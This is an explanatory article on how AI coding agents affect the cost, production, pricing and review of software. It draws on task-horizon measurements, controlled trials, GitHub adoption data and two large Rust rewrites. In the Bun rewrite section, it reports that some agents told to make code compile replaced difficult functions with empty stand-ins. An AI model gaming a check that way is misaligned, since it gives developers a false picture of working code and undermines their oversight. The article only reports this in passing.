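# Automated software development and the economics of cheap software

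## How software is made, priced and sold

Automated software development is the use of AI systems to write and change computer programs. Since 2025 its main tools have been coding agents, which plan, write, run and correct code over many steps, whereas earlier tools only suggested the next line. Coding agents have sharply lowered the cost of writing code. It is much less clear how this affects the number of developers companies employ, their choice between buying and building software, and the prices software companies can charge. One common view, the cheap-software argument, is that software will sell for little as a product, while the platforms, data and services that people use with it will gain value.

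### The stages of production

A program begins with a decision about what it should do and for whom. Developers then write the code, test it and review each other's changes, and the team releases a version to users. After that, someone has to operate the program (keep it running and secure) and maintain it (fix faults and adapt it as laws, hardware and users' needs change).

Deciding what to build is easy to underrate. In *Software Abundance*, Sarah Guo, writing as saranormous, asks whether ten people could now build DocuSign, the online service for signing contracts. Guo thinks they could probably write the code, but they would spend their time on edge cases, compliance, audit trails and what it means to "sign" something in different legal settings.

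The middle stages leave records that economists can count. A developer saves a set of related changes as a commit. Once the task is complete, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes into the project. Colleagues inspect it and ask for corrections before they accept it. From time to time the team packages the project as a release, a numbered version issued to users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) arranges these records in a hierarchy in which lines of code make up files, files make up commits, and so on through pull requests and projects to releases.

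Estimates of how much of a developer's week goes on writing code vary widely, mostly because they define it differently. Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Time Warp*, surveyed 484 developers at Microsoft in mid-2024 and found that coding took about 11 per cent of the week, slightly less than meetings and other communication. Debugging took about 9 per cent, designing systems 6 and reviewing code 5. The exact shares deserve little weight, because only 8 per cent of invited developers completed the survey and Microsoft was in the middle of a security drive. Two industry surveys cited in *Knowledge Activation* (2026), by the research firm IDC and the software company Atlassian, both found a share of 16 per cent, while a broad definition that includes debugging and tidying old code raises it above 60 per cent. A small field study, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity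 Assessment* (2026), found 29 per cent among 21 developers. If the share is 16 per cent, a tool that wrote all new code instantly and did nothing else would free about a sixth of the week. A tool that also debugged and tested code could free far more.

Organizations usually run and maintain software for much longer than they spent writing it. US federal agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on information technology. They have typically spent about 80 per cent of this on running and maintaining existing systems, according to *Information Technology* (2025), a report by GAO, the government's audit office. That figure covers more than software. Some federal systems are also decades old, so a young company's share is probably lower.

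### Three generations of coding tools

Demirer and colleagues sort the tools by how much they do without a person. Autocomplete came first. GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, suggested snippets of code for the developer to accept or ignore while typing. From early 2025, agents began to work beside the developer. In tools such as Claude Code and Cursor, the developer describes a task, and the agent searches the project, edits several files, runs tests and corrects its own mistakes while the developer watches and approves the changes.

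Agents that work alone followed within months. GitHub introduced one in May 2025. A developer assigns it a written task, as they would a colleague, and the agent starts up on a cloud computer, makes and tests its changes, and returns a draft pull request for review. The two kinds of agent have since become harder to tell apart, because Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way.

Each generation of coding tools enters production at a later point. Autocomplete speeds up the writing of lines. Agents working beside the developer produce whole files and help with commits and pull requests, while agents working alone produce these themselves. In Demirer and colleagues' model, none of these tools yet acts on the last layers, where a team assembles a project and decides to release it. The model also treats most agent output as worthless until a person has reviewed it.

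That last assumption depends on the elasticity of substitution, economists' measure of how easily one input can replace another. Suppose a team can review ten pull requests a day and agents raise the supply from ten to fifty. If unreviewed code is useless, the team still merges ten. The elasticity is then zero, and the team needs code and review in fixed proportion. A high elasticity would mean that plentiful code could make up for scarce review.

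### Fixed cost, marginal cost and the standard product

A product's fixed cost is the cost of making it at all, and its marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more customer. Both are high for a car maker. Software has a high fixed cost, mostly developers' pay, but a marginal cost close to zero, since a copy is only a download. Varian, in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, calls this cost structure, which textbooks use as a simplification, the baseline case for information goods.

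Suppose a software product costs $10 million to build and has 10,000 customers, so each customer's share is $1,000. If building becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls to $1 million and each share to $100. If only ten customers needed an equally elaborate product, each would have to pay $1 million at the old cost, and it would probably never be built. At the new cost, each would pay $100,000. Each customer's share falls by 90% in both cases, but that saves a customer of the mass-market product $900 and a customer of the niche product $900,000.

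A product's fixed cost also determines the smallest market worth serving. If no customer will pay more than $5,000, a product that costs $10 million to develop needs at least 2,000 customers to cover that cost, and one that costs $1 million needs at least 200. High fixed costs therefore favoured standard products that suited thousands of customers fairly well over products tailored to a few.

American price records fit this account. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, reported in *Recognition of Business and Government Expenditures for Software as Investment* that the price of packaged software fell by about 10 per cent a year from the early 1960s to 1998, while the price of software that businesses wrote for themselves rose by about 4 per cent a year. BEA attributed the fall to economies of scale, because each program sold more copies as computers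 spread. Some of the contrast comes from BEA's method, which derived the in-house price from wages and other inputs and assumed that one-off programs bring no such economies. Still, buyers shifted towards packaged products as the theory predicts, and these grew from about 8 per cent of software investment in the 1970s to 26 per cent in 1998.

Cheaper development does not change the marginal cost of software, which is no longer trivial for some newer software. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, separates software that agents write from software that uses an AI model while it runs. A payroll program written by an agent costs as little to copy as one written by people, but a program that calls an AI model to answer each request uses paid computing power, so its vendor's costs grow with use.

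### How customers get software and pay for it

Custom software is made to one buyer's specifications, usually by an outside firm. When the buyer's own staff write it, the national accounts record it as in-house, or "own-account", software. Packaged software is a standard product that a vendor sells to many buyers. Private investment in the United States in 2024 was $334.6 billion for packaged software and $97.4 billion for in-house software, according to *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025), a series in FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database.

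Vendors once sold packaged software as copies that customers installed, but since about 2000 many have rented it out instead. With subscription software, or SaaS (software as a service), the vendor runs the program and customers use it over the internet for as long as they pay. The fee covers the code, hosting, updates and usually support. Many vendors charge by the seat, meaning one named user, so a company with 200 users at $50 each per month pays $120,000 a year. Under this pricing, the vendor's income depends on how many of its customers' employees use the software, regardless of how much work the software does.

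A customer's switching cost is the money, time and risk involved in moving to another supplier. It tends to be high for a system of record, the application that holds an organisation's authoritative data, such as payroll or customer records. Varian mentions a study of the large systems that companies use to run finance, stock and staffing. Installing one cost eleven times the price of the software, including consultants, retraining and new infrastructure.

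Open-source software is code that its makers publish for anyone to use and change, generally at no charge. It has been available for decades without putting commercial vendors out of business. A large part of the reason is that someone still has to choose the code, adapt it, check it and keep it working (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026, *The Customer Is the Builder*).

### Three meanings of "cheap"

Software can be cheap to write, to own or to buy, and much of the disagreement about AI and software comes from confusing the three.

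Cheap to write refers to the cost of producing working code. Coding agents act on this cost most directly.

Software is cheap to own if an organisation spends little on it over its whole life. For a customer that builds its own tool, Malo and colleagues list the costs of implementing, verifying, hosting and maintaining it, and of moving data and staff over to it, plus the expected cost of failures. If a hypothetical program costs $1 million over its life, including $200,000 to write the code, making the writing ten times cheaper cuts the total by 18 per cent, to $820,000. The real saving might be larger, because agents can also do some of the maintenance, or smaller if the code they write needs more checking and repair.

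"Cheap to buy" refers to the price a vendor charges, which need not follow the vendor's costs. A vendor that charged only its marginal cost would never recover what it spent on development, so software prices are normally higher than marginal cost. The gap depends on rival products, switching costs and whether the customer could plausibly build a substitute. If a vendor's development costs fall by 90%, it may keep the savings until a competitor forces its price down.

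Forrester's *When Code Is Free, What's Left To Sell?* describes the managing director of a 70-person electronics firm in Hong Kong who is replacing all of the firm's subscription software with programs written by agents. The personnel system took 48 hours to build, after a two-hour interview in which the personnel manager explained to an AI model how the work is done. The firm is saving tens of thousands of dollars a month in fees. The software was cheap to write, but it will take years to learn whether it is cheap to own, because the director never reads the code, and Forrester warns that the cost of maintaining code nobody understands builds up unnoticed. Forrester also doubts that the example applies to products such as Workday, a personnel system whose value lies in compliance rules that satisfy auditors in 30 jurisdictions.

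### The cheap-software argument

The weak form of the argument is that when code becomes easy to produce, the things needed alongside it become the bottleneck. Schieferdecker names reliable data, computing power and energy, skill in verification and security, and human judgement about goals. The programmer Kent Beck, who calls the process "programming deflation", expects value to move to knowing what to build and making many cheap pieces work together. He declines to predict whether there will be more programmers or fewer. This form of the argument does not require software to become free.

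A stronger claim is that software itself will sell for almost nothing. NewsX reported that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told an interviewer at Davos in 2026 that "Software is going to become cheap, maybe essentially free". He also said that developers may soon no longer need to spread a program's cost over millions of users. Anthropic sells access to the AI models that coding agents run on, so it stands to gain if this happens.

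Building the invented $10 million product would have to become 10,000 times cheaper before a single customer could build all of it for the $1,000 it used to pay as one of 10,000 customers. But few customers need the whole product. If one needs a hundredth of the features, and cost is proportional to features, a hundredfold fall in cost is enough. The strong form is therefore much more plausible for a tool that merges PDF files than for a system of record.

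Both forms rely on the idea of a complement, a good that becomes more valuable when another good used with it becomes cheaper. Printers and ink are the usual example. Varian cites an estimate that Hewlett-Packard's printer-supplies division made $500 million in operating profit on $2.4 billion of sales, while the rest of the company lost $100 million on $9.2 billion. Hewlett-Packard sold both goods and chose to make the printer cheap, but when a software vendor is forced to cut its prices, another company may be the one selling the complement.

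Complements can make up a larger share of a program's cost without earning more. In the $1 million program above, everything other than writing rises from 80 per cent of lifetime cost to about 98 per cent, but spending on it does not increase. For complements to earn more, people generally have to use more software. The elasticity of demand measures how much more they buy as software gets cheaper: it is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. If a 10 per cent price cut raises purchases by 20 per cent, the elasticity is about 2 and total spending rises by 8 per cent. If purchases rise by only 5 per cent, the elasticity is about 0.5 and total spending falls by 5.5 per cent.

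Malo and colleagues divide the question of customers building their own software into steps that can fail separately, and the wider argument can be divided the same way. Its strong form requires every step from cheap code to falling prices to hold, while its weak form could be right even if customers keep buying software as before.

| Link | What decides it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
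| Agents make code cheap to write | Price of AI use, plus human time spent directing and checking | Tasks cost as much as before once checking time is included |
| Cheap code becomes finished software | Elasticity of substitution between code and human review | Commits multiply while releases barely move |
| Lower cost leads people to use much more software, which supports demand for developers | Elasticity of demand | Use stays flat and firms need fewer developers |
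| Customers build what they used to buy | Lifetime cost of building against buying | Customers renew subscriptions they could replace |
| Vendors have to cut prices | Switching costs and competition | Vendors' prices and margins hold |
| Open-source code stays plentiful | What maintainers get in return for their work | Maintainers abandon or close their projects |
| Platforms, data and services gain value | Who controls the scarce complement | Revenue stays with application vendors, or competition passes the gain to customers |

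## What coding agents do to the cost of writing software

A coding agent makes software cheaper to write only if the human time it saves is worth more than the model fees plus the time people spend instructing the agent and checking its work. Whether it does varies widely by task, and some of the most striking successes so far come from work that suits agents unusually well.

### From a request to tested code

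Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add each customer's tax number to a company's invoices. The agent consists of an AI model and a program called the scaffold, which lets the model use tools. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of possible actions, such as searching the project or opening a file. The model picks one, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next. After reading some of the project's files, the agent edits the invoice template and runs the project's tests. If a test fails, the scaffold sends the error message to the model, which tries another edit. The loop ends when the tests pass or the agent reaches a set limit, and the developer receives a proposed change to review.

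Model providers, the companies that sell access to the models, usually charge for each token (a fragment of a word) that a model reads or writes. An agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step. In a rewrite of a program called Bun, described below, the models read about 78 billion tokens and wrote 0.7 billion. Most of what they read was text they had already processed, which providers normally charge less for. Kristensen and Klicius (2026), in *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality*, point out that shorter outputs can raise the cost of a whole task. This could happen if an overly short answer led to several more rounds of work, because the agent would reread much of its earlier work in each one.

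The agent types the code, looks up what it needs, and does much of the repeated running and fixing. The developer still has to decide what the change should do, and may have to explain it in more detail than they would to a colleague who knows the project. The code is also harder for the developer to check because they did not write it.

Some invented figures show how these costs interact. A change takes a developer four hours by hand, which costs $400 at $100 an hour. With an agent, the developer spends half an hour writing instructions and an hour checking the result, which comes to $160 with $10 in model charges. If the agent fails half the time and the developer then does the job by hand, the expected cost is $160 plus half of $400, or $360, a saving of 10 per cent. If the agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the expected cost is $240, a saving of 40 per cent. If checking took two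 and a half hours instead of one, the agent would have to succeed about 78 per cent of the time to break even.

Good automated tests improve these odds because they catch many failures before the developer sees the code. The agent can then try again, which uses more tokens but no human time.

### How long a task agents can finish

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with the task horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. Agents attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating their success rate to the time the humans took. An agent's 50 per cent horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent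 success rate. The 80 per cent horizon is defined the same way and is shorter.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50 per cent success rate is an average, and an agent can succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A developer who learns which tasks an agent can do should therefore save more than the average rate implies.

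Malo and colleagues calculate that the 50 per cent horizon of leading models has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, a sevenfold rise each year. It rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 17.4 hours for a model released in April 2026. That model's 80 per cent horizon was only 3.1 hours, so anyone who needs the higher success rate has to give it much shorter tasks.

The series ends with models from April 2026, mainly because the tasks had become too easy for the agents, so its end does not show that progress stopped. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* already described the task collection as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 17.4-hour figure is above that limit. Another reason is METR's limited capacity, since each evaluation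 takes at least a week or two.

Even where the measurements are reliable, they probably overstate how well agents can replace experienced staff. The professionals METR timed had little background on each task, much like a new hire, and would have been faster on a project they knew. The tasks also have clear goals that a computer can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

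Newer benchmarks cover later models, though none extends METR's curve. In Vibe Code Bench, an agent has up to five hours or 1,000 turns to build a web application from a short description. In October 2026, Malo and colleagues picked nine recent models from its leaderboard, including the leader, which scored from 86 to 92 per cent. These scores are averages over tests of individual functions, so an application could score 90 per cent and still be unable to take a payment. On FrontierSWE, another coding benchmark, the best score among the recent Gemini, Grok and open-weight models in Malo and colleagues' comparison was 65.5.

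### What a fixed result costs

The price of a given level of performance has fallen even faster than horizons have grown. On the Aider coding benchmark, the cheapest run that solved at least 60 per cent of the tasks cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by August 2025, a 39-fold fall in eight months, according to Malo and colleagues.

A fall of that size would save little on the invoice change above. Dividing the $10 model charge by 39 lowers the cost of using the agent from $160 to about $150, because nearly all of that cost is the developer's time. Cheaper models matter far more for large jobs in which agents do most of the checking themselves. The Aider figure also holds quality fixed, but developers often move to newer models and harder tasks, so a team's total bill can rise even as the price of a given result falls.

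### Two large rewrites

Two projects in 2026 show what agents can do when a company spends heavily on them. In both, a team moved its software to Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects many memory errors. The first project was Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. Its creator describes the rewrite in Sumner (2026), *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. The second was the Copilot runtime, which runs the agent sessions behind GitHub's coding products.

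| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Original language | Zig | TypeScript |
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig | More than 800,000 lines of new Rust |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Staffing | One engineer, with up to 64 agents at a time | One lead engineer, with teammates who reviewed the work and built connecting software |
| Model charges | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
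| Method | All at once | In stages, while releases continued |

Sumner began with three hours of discussion with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which produced a guide to translating Zig into Rust. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust, two others looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the changed code, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. The agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests.

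Agents sharing a copy of the project disrupted each other's work. When told to make the code compile, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner generally responded by changing the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code by hand, and he spent most of the 11 days monitoring the agents. Willison (2026) called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", which is a reason not to expect the same result from a casual user.

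Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the same work. If each costs an employer $200,000 a year, that would have cost $600,000. The project instead cost $165,000 in model charges and about $6,000 for 11 days of one engineer's time. On those assumptions, the cost fell about 3.5-fold and the calendar time about 33-fold. If an engineer costs $400,000 a year, the cost fell almost sevenfold.

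These sums leave out the work done after the agents' code was merged, including 11 rounds of security review and the repair of 19 known regressions (faults introduced by the rewrite). The estimate of the manual cost is also Sumner's own, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. An unreleased Anthropic model did much of the rewriting.

GitHub advertised its migration of the Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) calls this true in a narrow sense, given what the engineer's teammates did, and notes that no person read all 800,000 lines. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the team merged the new code in 128 pull requests and relied on both automated tests and human review.

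The agents did not save either company money that it would otherwise have spent. Toub (2026), the lead engineer at GitHub, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". Sumner says much the same of Bun, where the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the old code's bugs one by one.

### Why rewrites are the favourable case

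A rewrite has an unusually complete specification, because the old program already does what the new one should. Bun also had a test suite that worked regardless of which language Bun was written in. On one operating system, it ran about 60,000 tests containing almost 1.4 million checks. When an agent made a mistake, a test usually exposed it, and the only cost of trying again was the price of the tokens.

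Rewrites by hand tend to overrun because colleagues keep adding features to the original, which the new version then has to match. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how an estimate of nine months can turn into two years or more. A rewrite that takes 11 days largely avoids this problem because the original hardly changes in that time.

Tests catch only what someone thought to test. Most of Bun's 19 regressions came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a step ran normally in developers' test versions, but Rust's compiler dropped it from the released version.

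OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes three engineers who used its Codex agent to build a new product, starting with no human-written code. After five months it contained about a million lines. The Bun rewrite added about as many, but took 11 days of one engineer's attention, compared with roughly 15 engineer-months at OpenAI. Better models explain some of the gap, since OpenAI's project began with GPT-5, and lines of code are a crude measure of work. But OpenAI's engineers also had to work out what to build, while Sumner was mostly spared this because he was rewriting an existing program. Agents have since produced new code much faster than in OpenAI's project, as in the Craft suite of office and creative programs, but its developers rate most of the programs as early versions.

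### What the controlled trials found

Projects like these have no comparison group. A controlled trial randomly assigns work to be done with or without AI, so it can separate the effect of the tool from the choice of task. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) reviews two early trials that found speedups. In a 2023 trial, developers using GitHub Copilot finished set tasks about 55 per cent faster, and a later trial at Google found a 21 per cent speedup.

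In METR's trial in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks in projects they knew well. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had forecast a 24 per cent speedup, and afterwards they still believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, according to Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR. Farrag attributes the slowdown to checking the AI's work, which on a mature project can take longer than the AI saves. The tools have improved so much since then that the finding is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of speed, but it remains a good reason to distrust developers' own estimates.

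METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that with AI, tasks took the returning developers 18 per cent less time (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and the new developers 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include no effect.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Suppose AI saves 5 per cent of the time on half of all tasks and 50 per cent on the other half. The true average is 27.5 per cent, but if developers hold back all the tasks in the second group, the trial's estimate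 will be 5 per cent. The time spent on each task was also hard to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside re-analysis, estimates that AI sped up the work remaining in the sample by 6 per cent overall, and by 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. Any very large gains must therefore lie mostly in work that developers withheld from the trial, or in newer tools. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but cannot say how much. The trial also predates the model that rewrote Bun.

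### AI bills and the share of code that AI writes

Heavy use of agents can cost as much as an engineer. GitHub's $120,000 over 14.5 weeks comes to about $8,300 a week, or $430,000 a year at that rate. That project was exceptional and had an end date, so it is a poor guide to an ordinary developer's bill, where the sensible limit on spending depends on the time saved. If a developer costs $200,000 a year and agents free 10 per cent of the working week, the agents are worth up to $20,000 a year, or about $1,700 a month. If they free only 4 per cent, the limit is $8,000 a year.

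Companies more often publicise how much of their code AI writes. Farrag cites a GitHub estimate that AI suggestions made up 46 per cent of code in the settings it tracked in 2025. Kwa believes that AI now writes almost all code at Anthropic. These shares are a poor guide to cost because they are based on lines of code and exclude the time people spend specifying and checking them. In METR's first trial, for example, tasks took longer when AI was allowed, yet among the 10 developers for whom a comparison was possible, finished changes contained between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines.

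Total output is more informative than the share. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa estimates what this means for a researcher's overall output, using a standard economic formula:

Overall gain = (growth in code output)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

The formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1, and that AI doesn't help with the other work. If coding took half of a researcher's time, an eightfold increase in code would give 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the output. If AI needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, which is Kwa's rough central estimate, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold and output is about 2.1 times the original.

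Kwa settles on about 2.5 and notes that others at METR disagree. The estimate would be too high if much of the extra code were barely useful, such as a diagram tool that nobody would have written by hand. Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress, though that pace also depends on computing power.

The result depends heavily on how much time developers spent coding before. In the two industry surveys cited earlier, they spent 16 per cent of the week writing code. At that share, the same eightfold increase gives a gain of only about 40 per cent (8^0.16 ≈ 1.4).

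## Why more code has not meant as much more finished software

Coding agents have increased how much code developers write far more than how much software they finish. The most detailed evidence comes from Demirer and colleagues, who studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. They estimate that a developer who has adopted all three generations of coding tools makes about 180 per cent more commits but works on only about 50 per cent more projects and contributes to about 30 per cent more releases.

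### How the comparison works

The researchers first had to find out when each developer began using a tool. For autocomplete, they used Microsoft's records of who subscribed to GitHub Copilot in 2022, when Copilot's only AI feature was autocomplete. Agents often leave traces in public projects. For example, Claude Code reads an instruction file called CLAUDE.md, so a developer's first change to such a file gives a starting date.

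People often adopt a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work, so a simple before-and-after comparison would make the tool look responsible for the extra work. Demirer and colleagues therefore paired each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool, had a similar record over the previous 12 weeks, and was active on the same date one year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 were probably using it privately. They estimated a tool's effect as the change in the adopter's weekly output minus the change in the matched developer's. The main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial experimenting is over.

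Before adoption, the output of the two groups moved in parallel. The researchers also ran the same comparison on two tools without AI. They found no lasting effect from GitHub Pro, a paid subscription. Docker, which packages programs so that they run on any machine, showed a gain of about 23 per cent in commits. Agents working beside the developer raised commits by 109 per cent, and most of that gain would remain even if the whole Docker figure were bias.

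The percentages are averages across people, so someone who makes one commit a week counts as much as someone who makes a hundred. If the first goes from 1 to 2 and the second from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 per cent, but their combined commits rise by only 11 per cent. The least active quarter of developers gained 217 per cent from agents working beside them, while the most active quarter gained 62 per cent, so total output probably rose by a smaller percentage than the average.

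### From lines of code to releases

Commits rose by about 40 per cent with autocomplete, by 140 per cent in total once developers also used agents working beside them, and by 180 per cent in total once they added agents working alone. The gains shrink at nearly every step towards a finished product.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Agents beside the developer | Agents working alone | All three |
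|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | +30% |

Agents write wordier code, which inflates the first row. But the decline also appears with autocomplete, where developers accepted or rejected each suggestion. The number of lines per commit did not fall, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller commits.

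If developers worked the same hours as before, 180 per cent more commits means 64 per cent less time per commit, while 30 per cent more releases means only 23 per cent less time per release. The fall in the cost of writing code is therefore a poor guide to the fall in the cost of finished software.

The release figure is the least certain in the table. Most developers had no release in the weeks before they adopted a tool, so the researchers had to leave them out. The commit analysis covered about 17,300 Claude Code users, but the release analysis covered only 2,800. Releases by those 2,800 users rose by 29 per cent, while the separate estimates for two other agents were close to zero. The count also ignores how much each release contains, so a team that still issues one version a month, but with twice as many improvements in it, shows no gain.

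The data cover only public projects. According to GitHub's internal records for November 2025, this method finds 24 per cent of the people who use agents that work alone, but 73 per cent of what those people do with them. The tools also improved during the study. Among early users of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. All the developers in the sample had adopted their tools by the end of that year, so the estimates may well be too low for the models of late 2026.

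### The bottleneck in numbers

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with their layered model, in which each step combines the previous step's output with new human effort. How much of a gain in one step carries through to the next depends on the weight of that output in the next step and on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the output can replace effort. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for human work.

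A simplified version has one step and gives the two inputs equal weight:

output = (0.5·A^-3 + 0.5·H^-3)^(-1/3)

A is AI-assisted code, H is human effort such as reviewing and testing, and both start at 1. The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity, because (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If A doubles, the first term falls from 0.5 to 0.0625. The sum is then 0.5625, so output is 0.5625^(-1/3), or 1.21, a gain of 21 per cent. If A grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and output approaches only 0.5^(-1/3), or 1.26.

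| Code (A) | Human effort (H) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.10 |

The full model has five such steps between lines of code and releases. Demirer and colleagues estimated its parameters from the autocomplete results alone, because autocomplete affects only the writing of lines. The best fit gives incoming material a weight of 0.75. If output at one step is G times its old level, output at the next step is (0.75·G^-3 + 0.25)^(-1/3) times its old level. Starting from the measured 228 per cent gain in lines, this formula gives gains of 54, 30, 19, 13 and 9 per cent at the later steps. The measured gains were 51, 36, 11, 14 and 10 per cent.

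In the same chain, even unlimited lines of code would raise releases by only 9.5 per cent. So if the model is right, autocomplete had already produced nearly all the increase in releases that faster typing alone could bring. Agents working beside the developer raised releases by 20 per cent, about twice that limit, presumably because they also help with later steps.

The elasticity is uncertain because it comes from fitting two numbers to five results for a tool from 2022, and Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive. The ceiling is also very sensitive to the elasticity. In the one-step example, unlimited code would raise output by 26 per cent at an elasticity of 0.25, by 100 per cent at 0.5 and by 700 per cent at 0.75. At 1 or more there is no ceiling. The calculation also holds human effort fixed, but developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it.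 The table shows that with twice the code, 50 per cent more human effort would lift the gain from 21 to 68 per cent.

### What happened to review inside one company

Companies keep most enterprise software private, so public projects reveal little about it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal records of 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells subscription software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged, and the company did not limit their spending on AI tools.

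By April 2026 the average active developer at one company was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. AI's estimated contribution ranges from a 1.5-fold rise to the whole increase. The typical pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain from adopting AI was about 44 per cent in projects started since 2022. In older projects it was 12 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero, which fits the slowdown METR found among developers working on mature code.

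Because the number of developers also grew, the company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from 19 to 84 per cent. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 per cent, and a person approved about half of all pull requests without commenting.

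So the company met its target largely by changing how it checked code. Merged pull requests are also two steps before a release in Demirer and colleagues' chain, and this company's conditions were unusually favourable. In a broader set of records that Farrag cites, from more than 10,000 developers, merged pull requests rose by a similar amount, 98 per cent, but review time rose by 91 per cent and the organisations' measures of delivery stayed flat.

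Public projects have also relaxed human review. People review agents' pull requests less often than those of other people, although the gap is narrowing, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). Agents' pull requests also merge sooner. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) confirms this, but reports that the work of four out of five agents drew more comments than human work. At the company, however, AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging. That comparison holds the author, the month and the size of the change constant, while the public averages do not and may simply reflect agents being given smaller and more tightly defined jobs.

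### If agents also review and release

In the one-step example, output has a ceiling because H stays at 1. If agents did the reviewing, testing and releasing too, H could grow along with A. Doubling both would double output, which could keep growing until something else ran short, such as good decisions about what to build. If people still had to approve every release, their time would still limit output, though the limit would be higher if agents prepared the decision well.

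*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should check every proposed change automatically, and that people should approve only high-risk changes, new architectural choices and code subject to regulation. Some companies already go further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM, which forbids human review in its instructions to its agents.

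It is less clear that AI review eases people's workload in ordinary organisations. *Level Up!* also reports a survey at a large multinational company, where developers who used AI review were no less likely to have trouble keeping up. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that certain ways of working with AI reviewers were associated with shorter delays in some groups of projects, but with longer delays in projects that had rushed to adopt earlier AI tools. Neither result comes from an experiment, and teams with the worst backlogs may be the most eager to try AI review.

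### Defects and complexity

More code can also create more work for people later in the process. If doubling the code makes it harder to check, so that the same reviewers get through 10 per cent less, the gain in the one-step example falls from 21 to 10 per cent.

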